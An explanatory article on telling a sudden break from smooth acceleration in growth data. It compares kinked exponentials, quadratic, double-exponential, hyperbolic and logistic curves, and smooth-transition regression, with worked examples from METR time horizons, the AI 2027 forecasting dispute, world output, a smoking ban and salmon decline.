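# Telling a Sudden Break from Smooth Acceleration in Growth Data

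## Growth series and the two ways a trend can steepen

A growth series is a set of measurements, over time, of a quantity that grows. Examples include the yearly output of the world economy and the length of the programming task that the best AI system of the day can finish. Many such series have sped up at some point, and there are two ways to describe the change. The quantity may have grown at one steady rate until a certain date and at a higher steady rate afterwards. Or its growth rate may have been rising all along, with no special date in the record. Economists, epidemiologists and people who forecast AI progress all face this choice. The record alone is often not enough to decide, because the two descriptions can agree closely about the past even though they diverge soon after the data end.

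### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. That proportion, per year or per month, is its growth rate. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in a little over 23 years.

For very fast growth the doubling time is the handier figure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of the doubling time as 7 months, which comes to about 3.3-fold growth a year. For models from 2024 and 2025 it gives about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Two quantities that start at 1 and double at these speeds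 develop as follows:

| Months elapsed | Doubles every 7 months | Its logarithm (base 10) | Doubles every 3.5 months | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.60 | 16 | 1.20 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.90 | 64 | 1.81 |
| 28 | 16 | 1.20 | 256 | 2.41 |

On an ordinary graph, both quantities curve upward ever more steeply, which is easily mistaken for acceleration even though their growth rates are constant. A logarithmic scale avoids this by spacing values by ratio, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 8 to 16. Every seven months, the logarithms in the table rise by 0.30 for the slower quantity and 0.60 for the faster one. Because these steps are equal, each quantity plots as a straight line whose slope is its growth rate, and the faster quantity's line is twice as steep.

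So an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and any bend in the line is a change in the growth rate.

### Kinks, curves and jumps

A line on a logarithmic scale can steepen at a kink, where two straight segments meet at one date. The growth rate changes abruptly there, but the quantity itself does not jump. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes a kink in April 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for AI models that this research group builds from many benchmarks. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and by about 15 points a year after it.

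The line can also steepen through smooth acceleration, bending gently along its whole length. The growth rate is then a little higher each year than the year before, so any date given for the speed-up is arbitrary.

A series can also jump, which people often confuse with a kink. In a jump, the level shifts at one date, and the slope may stay the same. "Break" is the general word for a change at one date in the growth rate, the level or both. Public health researchers routinely distinguish jumps from kinks, since they often need to know whether a new law or vaccine changed the number of people who fall ill. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the standard equation, which has a starting level, a slope before the intervention, a change in level and a change in slope. Without the change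 in slope it describes a pure jump, and without the change in level a pure kink. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. They estimate that hospital admissions for acute coronary events dropped by 11 percent, and they treat the drop as a change in level because earlier evidence suggested that the acute cardiac risks of passive smoking disappear quickly.

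Researchers measure such effects by extending the old trend past the date of the break and comparing it with what happened. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* shows the extended trend as a dashed line. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the extended trend and the data stays constant after a pure jump, whereas after a kink it starts at zero and widens for as long as the new rate lasts.

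The difference grows with time. Suppose a quantity doubles every year. A one-off fourfold gain puts it two years ahead of its old trend, and it is still two years ahead ten years later. If instead its doubling time falls to six months and stays there, after ten years it is ten years ahead, at about a thousand times the old trend's level. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the recent speed-up in AI to developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct results. If that contribution stops soon, the commenter argues, it will have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total.

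A single break can contain both changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. On each measure, however, several steadily accelerating curves with no break also performed well.

### Why the choice matters

A made-up example shows how far apart the forecasts can be. A quantity starts at 1, doubles once a year for two years, and then doubles twice a year for two more, so its yearly values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64. The best-fitting smooth curve whose growth rate rises by the same amount every year has values of 1.0, 1.8, 4.5, 14.8 and 65.3, all within 13 percent of the kinked series. With ordinary measurement error, the two would be hard to tell apart.

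If both are extended, the kinked line reaches 1,024 two years after the last measurement and the smooth curve reaches about 3,100. After three years they reach 4,096 and about 33,000, so the smooth curve is about eight times as high. The gap widens because the kinked line keeps its new rate of two doublings a year, while the smooth curve's rate rises from about 2.4 doublings a year at the last measurement to about 3.6 three years later.

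A forecaster who decides that a trend has a kink must still choose where to put it. *Nonlinear regression*, a section of the forecasting textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, fits the winning times of the Boston marathon since 1897 with straight segments that bend in 1940 and 1980. Moving the later bend by five years gives very different forecasts, because the last segment is then fitted to different data. The textbook still recommends straight segments over polynomial curves for forecasting, because polynomials often give very unrealistic forecasts when extended. This is sound practical advice, but it doesn't show whether a particular series actually grew at a steady rate between breaks.

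The choice also affects what explanation people look for, because someone who finds a break wants to know what happened at that date. In the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, for example, one participant suggests that a change of slope in METR's time-horizon data came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering. The guess may be right, but an analyst of a growth series usually takes the date from the data and then looks for events around it, and in a busy field almost any month has an event that could serve as the cause. In the smoking study, by contrast, the law fixed the date before anyone looked at the admissions. Lopez Bernal and colleagues discourage even choosing the type of change (level, slope or both) by looking at the outcome data, because chance fluctuations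 are then more likely to be mistaken for effects.

Explaining smooth acceleration requires a mechanism that operated throughout. For world output, the usual candidate is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow faster growth. The Industrial Revolution needs no special cause under this explanation, but it is the main thing to explain if growth was instead a sequence of exponentials.

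### Noise and residuals

No real series lies exactly on a line or a curve. The gap between a measured value and the fitted value for the same date is called a residual. Part of it is noise, meaning measurement errors, luck and passing disturbances that no sensible curve should follow. Part of it may come from fitting the wrong curve. Noise scatters the points above and below the curve in no particular order, while a wrong curve leaves long runs of points on one side. In the marathon example, the residuals from a single straight line clearly show such runs.

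Residuals show that a trend has steepened more clearly than they show how it steepened. If an analyst fits one straight line to the logarithms of the made-up series above, the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. The residuals form a V if the trend has a kink and a U if it accelerates smoothly. The two shapes differ by at most about a sixth of a doubling, so errors of 20 or 30 percent in the individual measurements would be enough to make them hard to tell apart.

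Neighbouring measurements also tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A chance rise can therefore last several years and look like the start of a new trend.

Errors that all points share do less harm. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every value by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Errors that grow along the series are more dangerous because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out, with the available data, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger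 people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

### The quantities measured

Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines. A logarithmic scale is the natural choice for graphing both.

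Despite its name, the time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long the model works, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

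The ECI can be plotted without a logarithm. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the index and gives a model a higher score for doing well on harder ones. The numbers are arbitrary, but Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so steady progress should appear as a straight line on an ordinary graph. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 8 and 15 points a year mentioned earlier convert to doubling times of about 7.5 and 4 months, close to the 7 and 3.5 months in the table.

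Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that prediction. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over many such predictions. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of nine tenths 0.11, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes pretraining loss as a common measure for AI developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code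 and solving science problems.

Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so its slope gives the proportional rate at which perplexity changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight segments to OpenAI's figures, in which loss falls by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after it. Perplexity therefore falls by about 2 percent per year in the first segment and about 14 percent per year in the second.

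The AI measures have a problem that more data cannot fix. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure has a unit that always represents the same amount of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, but beyond that range difficulty rises with length again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on a logarithmic scale. A series of time horizons could steepen as models pass through that range and flatten beyond it, even if the models improve at a constant pace.

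## The candidate curves and what each predicts

To compare a sudden break with smooth acceleration, an analyst first has to write each as a formula. The table lists the usual candidates. Here y is the level of the series, t is time and ln y is the natural logarithm of y. The growth rate is the slope of ln y, and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate. The other letters are parameters that the analyst estimates from the data.

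| Curve | ln y | Growth rate at time t | Growth rate at level y | Parameters | Future if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a + bt | b | b | 2 | Doubling time stays the same |
| Piecewise exponential with a kink | a + bt up to date τ, then a + bt + c(t − τ) | b, then b + c | b, then b + c | 4 | New doubling time stays the same |
| Piecewise exponential with a kink and a jump | As above, with d added after τ | b, then b + c | b, then b + c | 5 | As above, from a shifted level |
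| Quadratic on the log scale | a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | √(b² + 4c(ln y − a)) | 3 | Growth rate rises by equal amounts |
| Double exponential | a + e^(b + ct) | c e^(b + ct) | c(ln y − a) | 3 | Growth rate rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbolic | −(1/B) ln[sB(T − t)] | 1/[B(T − t)] | s y^B | 3 | Infinite at date T |
| Logistic | ln K − ln(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | r/(1 + e^(r(t − m))) | r(1 − y/K) | 3 | Levels off at K |
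| Product of staggered logistics | a + the logarithm of each wave's factor | Sum of one hump per wave | No single formula | 1, plus 3 per wave | Depends on whether new waves come |

The two growth-rate columns describe the same curve but suggest different mechanisms. A disaster that halves the quantity would also lower its growth rate if that rate depends on the level, but not if it depends on the date.

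### Exponentials with and without a break

The exponential is the only curve in the table whose growth rate depends on neither the date nor the level. A kink adds two parameters, the change in rate and the date of the change, and a jump adds a third.

If an analyst takes the break date from outside the data, the model has one fewer parameter to fit. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, did this with an index of small-arms technology that runs from medieval bows to assault rifles. They put the break at 1832 because an earlier author had argued that technological change sped up drastically that year, and because the percussion cap and the Minié ball date from about then. They also let each period have its own level, so their curve can jump as well as bend.

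A piecewise exponential predicts that growth will continue at its latest rate. But the formula doesn't specify what causes breaks or when the next one will occur. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, therefore expect it to forecast poorly, because an analyst who has allowed two trends has no grounds for ruling out a third.

### Three kinds of smooth acceleration

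The quadratic is the mildest of the three accelerating curves. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, as in the smooth curve from the previous section's made-up example. If the curve is extended far enough back, the rate turns negative, which implies that the quantity was once shrinking. This rules out the quadratic for most very long histories, though it may not matter over a decade.

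In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil (2005) derives this curve for computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He assumes that knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources devoted to the field, and that computing power is proportional to knowledge. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to resources, so if resources grow exponentially, the growth rate does too. By Kurzweil's count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by 2005.

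Of the three accelerating curves, the hyperbola accelerates fastest. The next table compares the three with a plain exponential. At year 0, all four curves equal 1 and are growing at one doubling per year. In the accelerating curves, the growth rate at year 0 is also rising, at 0.2 doublings per year per year.

| Year | Exponential | Quadratic | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
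| −2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 49 | 70 | 265 |
| 5 | 32 | 181 | 386 | infinite |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 4.1 billion | – |

The accelerating curves are within about 6 percent of one another two years before year 0, but four years after year 0 the highest is more than five times the lowest. Nagy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they fitted exponential, kinked, double exponential and hyperbolic curves to six measures of computing, data storage and data transmission. The fitted curves were close together over the years with data and diverged widely beyond them.

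### Why a hyperbola reaches infinity

A hyperbola follows from the assumption that the growth rate rises with the level of the series, y. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the growth rate as s y^B, where s and B are positive constants. B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with y. If B were zero, the growth rate would be the constant s and the curve would be an exponential.

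The growth rate is the change in y per unit of time divided by y, so

dy/dt = s y^(1 + B).

The equation becomes simple if one follows the quantity u = y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows:

du/dt = −B y^(−B − 1) × dy/dt = −sB.

The right-hand side is a constant, so u falls in a straight line. A falling straight line hits zero at a definite date, here called T, and when u is zero y is infinite. Writing u as sB(T − t) and turning it back into y gives

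y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B).

The time remaining until T is 1/(B × the current growth rate). In the simplest case, B = 1, a quantity growing at 2 percent a year would reach infinity in 50 years. The doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T.

Adding up the doubling times gives the same result without calculus. Each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 8 years, the next ones take 4, 2, 1 and so on, so infinitely many fit into 16 years. Doublings also get shorter in a double exponential, but the nth one eventually takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

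The best-known hyperbola was fitted to world population in 1960 by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, they predicted, evidently tongue in cheek, that population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The best-fitting hyperbola for world output in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) went to infinity in 2004.

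No physical quantity becomes infinite, so every hyperbola fails at some point before T, though it can describe the data well until then. Roodman suggests reading the extrapolation as a sign that output may yet grow enormously, or that the system may prove unstable and collapse.

### Doublings that each take 10 percent less time

A hyperbola is also at the centre of a dispute about AI forecasts. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had suggested when METR first published its time-horizon trend that each doubling should take about 10 percent less time than the last.

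*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supports the scenario, uses this rule to forecast when AI will do all the coding that the best engineers do, faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave the rule a weight of 45 percent and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent. Each put most of the remaining weight on constant doubling times and 10 percent on lengthening ones. They started in March 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes, measured at an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's usual 50 percent, and set the first doubling at 4.5 months.

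The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. The first n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) months in total. As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total approaches 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest (months) | Months elapsed | 80% time horizon | Horizon at the same date if every doubling took 4.5 months |
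|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 10 | 1.7 | 29.3 | 256 hours | 23 hours |
| 20 | 0.6 | 39.5 | 131 work-years | 110 hours |
| 30 | 0.2 | 43.1 | 134,000 work-years | 191 hours |
| No limit | 0 | 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

The smooth curve through these points is a hyperbola. Each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, so 2^(−B) = 0.9, which makes B about 0.15. The horizon t months after the start is

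H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6),

where the exponent 6.6 is 1/B, or ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. This feedback is weak beside the one Roodman estimates for world output, where B is about 0.55 and each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before.

The choice of curve matters more when the required horizon is longer. Jurkovic's central guess was that full automation of coding requires a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, which the hyperbola reaches after 29 months and the exponential after 45. Lifland's was 10 years of work, which the hyperbola reaches after 37 months and the exponential after 73. These figures exclude the further speed-up from AI's own contribution to AI research, which the forecast adds under every curve.

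### The dispute over that curve

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the fullest defence of the shape, using two arguments. The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, because it has no longest task. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must go from finite to infinite by a definite date, which no exponential can do.

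The second argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, splitting work into parts and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Short tasks depend more on scattered pieces of specialised knowledge. An AI would therefore need to learn less to get from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal objects in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves and that nothing in the forecast justifies this one, or the figure of 10 percent. On the skills argument, titotal points out that the rule makes the step from one month to two take only about 60 percent as long as the step from one day to two. For language models, titotal thinks the opposite is more likely, because they learn from examples, and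 examples and tutorials are much more plentiful for short tasks. titotal also doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, since it would require success at tasks that take a person unlimited time.

The reply to that last point is that the horizon compares AI with people, so the AI only has to succeed often enough at whatever people can do, not solve problems of unlimited difficulty. This seems right as a reading of the definition. But the argument then shows only that the curve becomes vertical at some point, not when it starts to steepen or how fast it does so. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, but considers this unlikely.

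The 10 percent figure has less evidence behind it. The time until the curve reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the percentage reduction, so with a first doubling of 4.5 months, a 7 percent reduction puts infinity 64 months away and a 30 percent reduction puts it 15 months away. Both percentages come from Lifland, who was asked to judge from experience how much harder some coding projects are than others, without seeing what the answers implied. Lifland's answers worked out to a reduction of about 7 percent per doubling between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30 percent between weeks and years. On those judgements, the reduction grows with task length, and the curve is too steep at short horizons relative to long ones. The group kept the formula because it found no better one that was similarly simple, and moved its central estimate of the reduction to 8 percent.

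titotal's most striking observation is that the date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. A reader who reset the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a forecast that peaked in 2026. The derivation above shows what went wrong. In a hyperbola the growth rate belongs to the level, so anyone who lowers the starting level must also lengthen the first doubling. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Working back at 10 percent per doubling, the first one would take 16 years, and infinity would be about 163 years away. The AI Futures Project makes the same correction by shifting the whole curve to the right. The oddity therefore comes from changing one input alone and does not count against the hyperbola.

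The two sides hardly disagree about the data. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points: a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes 8.4 percent less time than the last, and "quadexp", which is quadratic on the log scale. Each has three parameters, and the difference in fit is negligible. By 2030 the hyperbola reaches an infinite horizon, while quadexp reaches a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the past, and says it bases its case on the two conceptual arguments and hardly at all on the recent speed-up.

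titotal also showed that the forecast's central curves, run backwards, matched the earlier data badly. The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug in the part of the code that handles AI's contribution to research, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast, keeps a superexponential trend as its default but lets users choose an exponential or a slower curve. So the weight a forecaster gives to the hyperbola is a judgement about what makes long tasks hard for AI, and the series of time horizons does little to support or refute it.

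### Logistic curves and their hidden ceilings

A logistic curve is the usual description of growth that runs into a limit. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), the two S-shaped curves that technology forecasters use most are the logistic and the Gompertz. The Gompertz curve's growth rate decays exponentially, which makes it effectively a double exponential in reverse.

On an ordinary graph, a logistic curve steepens until its midpoint, where the quantity y reaches half its ceiling K. On a logarithmic scale, it starts nearly straight and only flattens, because its proportional growth rate, r(1 − y/K), falls as y rises. A single logistic therefore cannot explain a rise in this rate.

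A logistic curve can easily be mistaken for an exponential in its early stages. Its relative growth rate is still 99 percent of the initial rate when the quantity is at 1 percent of its ceiling, and 90 percent when it is at 10 percent. Three doubling times before the midpoint, a pure exponential with the same start would be only an eighth higher than the logistic, and two doubling times before it, only a quarter higher. Measurement errors of 20 or 30 percent would obscure both differences. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high, but the logistic has only one doubling left.

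For the same reason, it is almost impossible to estimate the height of the ceiling from early data. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which the best AI score was then about 0.6. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and fitted only the rest of the curve, which reached their target of 1.5 in 2026. When titotal fitted the ceiling as well, it came out barely above the scores already achieved. That is hard to believe, since about a tenth of human attempts score above 1.22, but one can't tell this from the curve alone. titotal also notes that with an assumed ceiling of 1.4, the forecast would never have reached the target.

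### How staggered logistics imitate an exponential

Many technologies improve through a succession of methods, each of which improves rapidly, then slows, then stops improving. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that short stretches of a long exponential trend can look like S-curves, while the best performance across the whole field keeps growing exponentially.

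The arithmetic is simple if the gains multiply. Suppose that each method multiplies performance by a factor that climbs along a logistic path from 1 to F. With x = r(t − m), where m is the midpoint of that climb, the factor is

(1 + F e^x)/(1 + e^x).

If each method follows the previous one after a delay of (ln F)/r, the time steady growth at rate r would take to multiply performance by F, the numerator for each new method equals the denominator for the one before it, and the two cancel. Only the first numerator and the last denominator remain in the product. Between the first method and the last, performance grows exponentially at rate r, even though every component levels off.

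The timing does not have to be exact. With tenfold gains and twice that delay, the growth rate varies by about 15 percent around its average, but the level stays within about 6 percent of a straight line on the log scale. Few series are measured well enough to show such a small deviation. The line becomes an obvious staircase only when the delay is about four times as long. Growth on the steep parts is then nearly ten times as fast as on the flat ones.

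Staggered logistics can also imitate the other curves. If new methods start arriving more often at a certain date, the line has a kink, and if the gaps between methods shrink steadily, it accelerates smoothly. One extra logistic on top of a steady trend produces a jump spread over several months or years, which looks like a kink until that logistic levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani propose a two-logistic model of AI capabilities. If no new method follows the last one, growth stops, but there is little sign of this in the data until that method nears its midpoint.

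## Curves that contain both a break and a gradual change

A kink and a smooth curve are both special cases of a curve whose growth rate moves from one steady value to another over some stretch of time. An analyst can estimate the length of that stretch instead of choosing between the two. The series has a kink if the length is close to zero, and it accelerated smoothly throughout if the stretch is as long as the record.

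### A growth rate that changes over a width w

Suppose the growth rate starts near g1, ends near g2 and is halfway between them at date c. A logistic function describes such a change:

growth rate = g1 + (g2 − g1)/(1 + e^(−(t − c)/w)).

The transition width w sets how gradual the change is. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the way takes about 4.4w, so a width of one year means a change spread over four or five years. Adding up the growth rate over time gives the level on a logarithmic scale:

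ln y = constant + g1·t + (g2 − g1)·w·ln(1 + e^((t − c)/w)).

Long before c, the last term is close to zero and the curve is a straight line with slope g1. Long after c, the logarithm is close to (t − c)/w, so w cancels and the slope is g2. The two lines meet at c. As w shrinks to zero, the curve approaches these lines and becomes a kink. With a larger w, the curve bends more gradually, and its gap from the lines is widest at c, where it equals (g2 − g1)·w·ln 2. If c lies within the record and w is much longer than the record, the growth rate rises almost linearly over the record, and the curve is nearly the same as the quadratic of the previous section.

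The made-up series from the first section, with yearly values of 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64, shows why the estimate of w matters. The table gives the best fit to the series' logarithms at several widths, with c fixed at year 2. Growth rates are in doublings per year.

| Width w (years) | Early rate g1 | Late rate g2 | Largest miss, years 0–4 | Forecast for year 6 | Forecast for year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
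| 0 (kink) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 8% | 1,350 | 6,100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 11% | 1,800 | 10,200 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 3.3 | 12% | 2,500 | 19,200 |
| Very large (quadratic) | – | – | 13% | 3,100 | 33,000 |

The late rate rises with the width because a wide transition is still under way when the data end, so more of the increase must come after that point. With ordinary measurement error, every row would fit the data reasonably well. Outside knowledge can sometimes narrow the range of widths. For example, a width of two years requires a negative early rate, so an analyst who knows the quantity never shrank can reject that width.

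### Adding two exponentials already fixes a width

Economists can arrive at the same curve by combining two quantities, an old one that grows at rate g1 and a new one that grows at the faster rate g2. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination raises each to a power p, adds them, and takes the result to the power 1/p:

y = [(old)^p + (new)^p]^(1/p).

If c is the date at which the two are equal, then taking the old part outside the bracket gives

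ln y = constant + g1·t + (1/p)·ln(1 + e^(p(g2 − g1)(t − c))).

This is the logistic transition again, with

w = 1/(p(g2 − g1)).

Hanson models world output this way and explains that a power of 1 gives a plain sum, an infinite power gives an instant switch to the faster quantity, and a power near zero gives an endlessly slow transition.

A plain sum of exponentials fixes the width of the transition at 1/(g2 − g1). If one sector grows by 3 percent a year in an economy that otherwise grows by 1 percent, the width is 1/0.02 = 50 years, and the middle four-fifths of the change in the growth rate takes about 220 years. Anyone who fits a plain sum to such an economy therefore assumes a transition of more than two centuries. A faster transition requires a larger power p, and one ten times as fast requires p = 10.

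The power measures how abrupt a transition is relative to the growth rates, not in years. Hanson's fitted powers are 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which correspond to widths of roughly 550 and 100 years. The farming transition is still sharper by Hanson's measure, because its width is less than one doubling time of the farming economy, while the industrial transition's width is about 15 doubling times of the fitted industrial economy.

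### The statistical versions

The idea of estimating the width of the transition goes back to Bacon and Watts (1971), whose *Estimating the Transition Between Two Intersecting Straight Lines* deals with experimental data that seem to follow two different lines. They joined the lines with a curve that has a transition parameter and includes the sharp corner as a special case, then used a Bayesian procedure to work out how plausible each parameter value was.

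Lin and Teräsvirta (1994), in *Testing the Constancy of Regression Parameters Against Continuous Structural Change*, took a similar approach in economics. Many tests for a change in a relationship assumed a single abrupt break, but theirs allowed the parameters to change continuously over time. In the resulting method, smooth-transition regression, a logistic function of time moves the coefficients from one set of values to another. If the regression contains only a constant and the data are growth rates, this is exactly the curve above. Researchers usually report the speed of the transition, 1/w.

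The logistic function should act on the growth rate, not the level. If an analyst uses it to blend two intersecting lines on the logarithmic scale, the growth rate dips below g1 before the transition and overshoots g2 afterwards, each time by about a tenth of the total change in the rate. A reader could easily mistake the overshoot for a real burst of growth.

*Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications* (Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge, 2006) uses a simpler curve, in which a quadratic bend with centre c and half-width h joins two straight lines. If the curve is fitted to the logarithm of the data, the growth rate stays at g1 until c − h, rises linearly to g2 at c + h, and then stays there. A half-width of zero gives a kink, and a bend that covers the whole record gives a quadratic. When h is about 2.8w, the bend passes as far from the point where the two lines would meet as a logistic transition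 does.

Their main example is a decline rather than growth, but the problem is the same. The number of sockeye salmon in Rivers Inlet, British Columbia, was fairly stable from 1980 until about 1993 but had collapsed by 2000. The best-fitting bent cable is centred on 1992, with a half-width of 6 years, so the bend runs from 1986 to 1998. A kink in 1993 fits almost as well, as does a bend centred on 1990 with a half-width of 10 years, which covers the entire record. The decline could therefore have begun suddenly or accelerated for most of two decades, and the two histories call for different conservation measures. An abrupt start suggests a single event, such as the arrival of a predator, while a long bend suggests several causes or one that acted slowly.

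### How to read an interval for the width

An estimate of the width is of little use without an interval. The safest way to find one is to try many widths, refit the rest of the curve at each, and keep every width at which the fit is not much worse than the best. Chiu and colleagues do this for the centre and half-width together. For the salmon data, which have 21 yearly observations, their 95 percent cut-off keeps every pair whose sum of squared residuals is at most about a third larger than the smallest possible.

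An interval for the transition width that excludes zero is evidence of a gradual change. If the interval runs from zero to some modest value, the change took no longer than that and may have been abrupt. It cannot show that the change was instantaneous, because a sufficiently narrow transition always fits about as well as a kink. If the interval runs from zero to the length of the record, the data cannot distinguish a kink from smooth acceleration. The interval then has no real upper limit, because all widths much longer than the record give nearly the same quadratic.

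The more common interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly here. Hillebrand, Medeiros and Xu (2012), in *Asymptotic Theory for Regressions with Smoothly Changing Parameters*, fit a smooth-transition regression to 180 quarters of US inflation and find two transitions. On their rescaled time axis, the transition speeds are 20 and 60, with standard errors of 14 and 84. Both intervals include negative speeds, which have no meaning in this model. An abrupt break corresponds to an infinite speed, so neither interval can include one, however weak the data.

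Chiu and colleagues simulated data to see how often their method gives a clear answer. In one set of 100 runs, they generated 21 points with about as much noise as the salmon data and a bend across the middle third. The 95 percent region still included a kink in 90 of the runs. In another set with the same amount of noise, the true curve had a kink, but the best fit was a kink in only 47 runs. At this noise level, then, the best-fitting width is weak evidence of how abrupt the change was. The 95 percent level is also only approximate, because the usual theory assumes a true bend of non-zero width and enough data to locate it.

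The method works well when the data have very little noise. Chiu and colleagues also analyse an experiment, previously studied by Bacon and Watts, that relates the height of a band of stagnant water to the rate at which water flows down an incline. The best-fitting bend runs from −0.373 to 0.484 on the logarithm of the flow rate, about a third of the range covered. Although there are only 29 measurements, they rule out a kink at more than 98 percent confidence. By contrast, a kink, a narrow bend and many quadratics fit Francis Galton's 934 records of the heights of parents and children about equally well, because heights vary so much around any curve.

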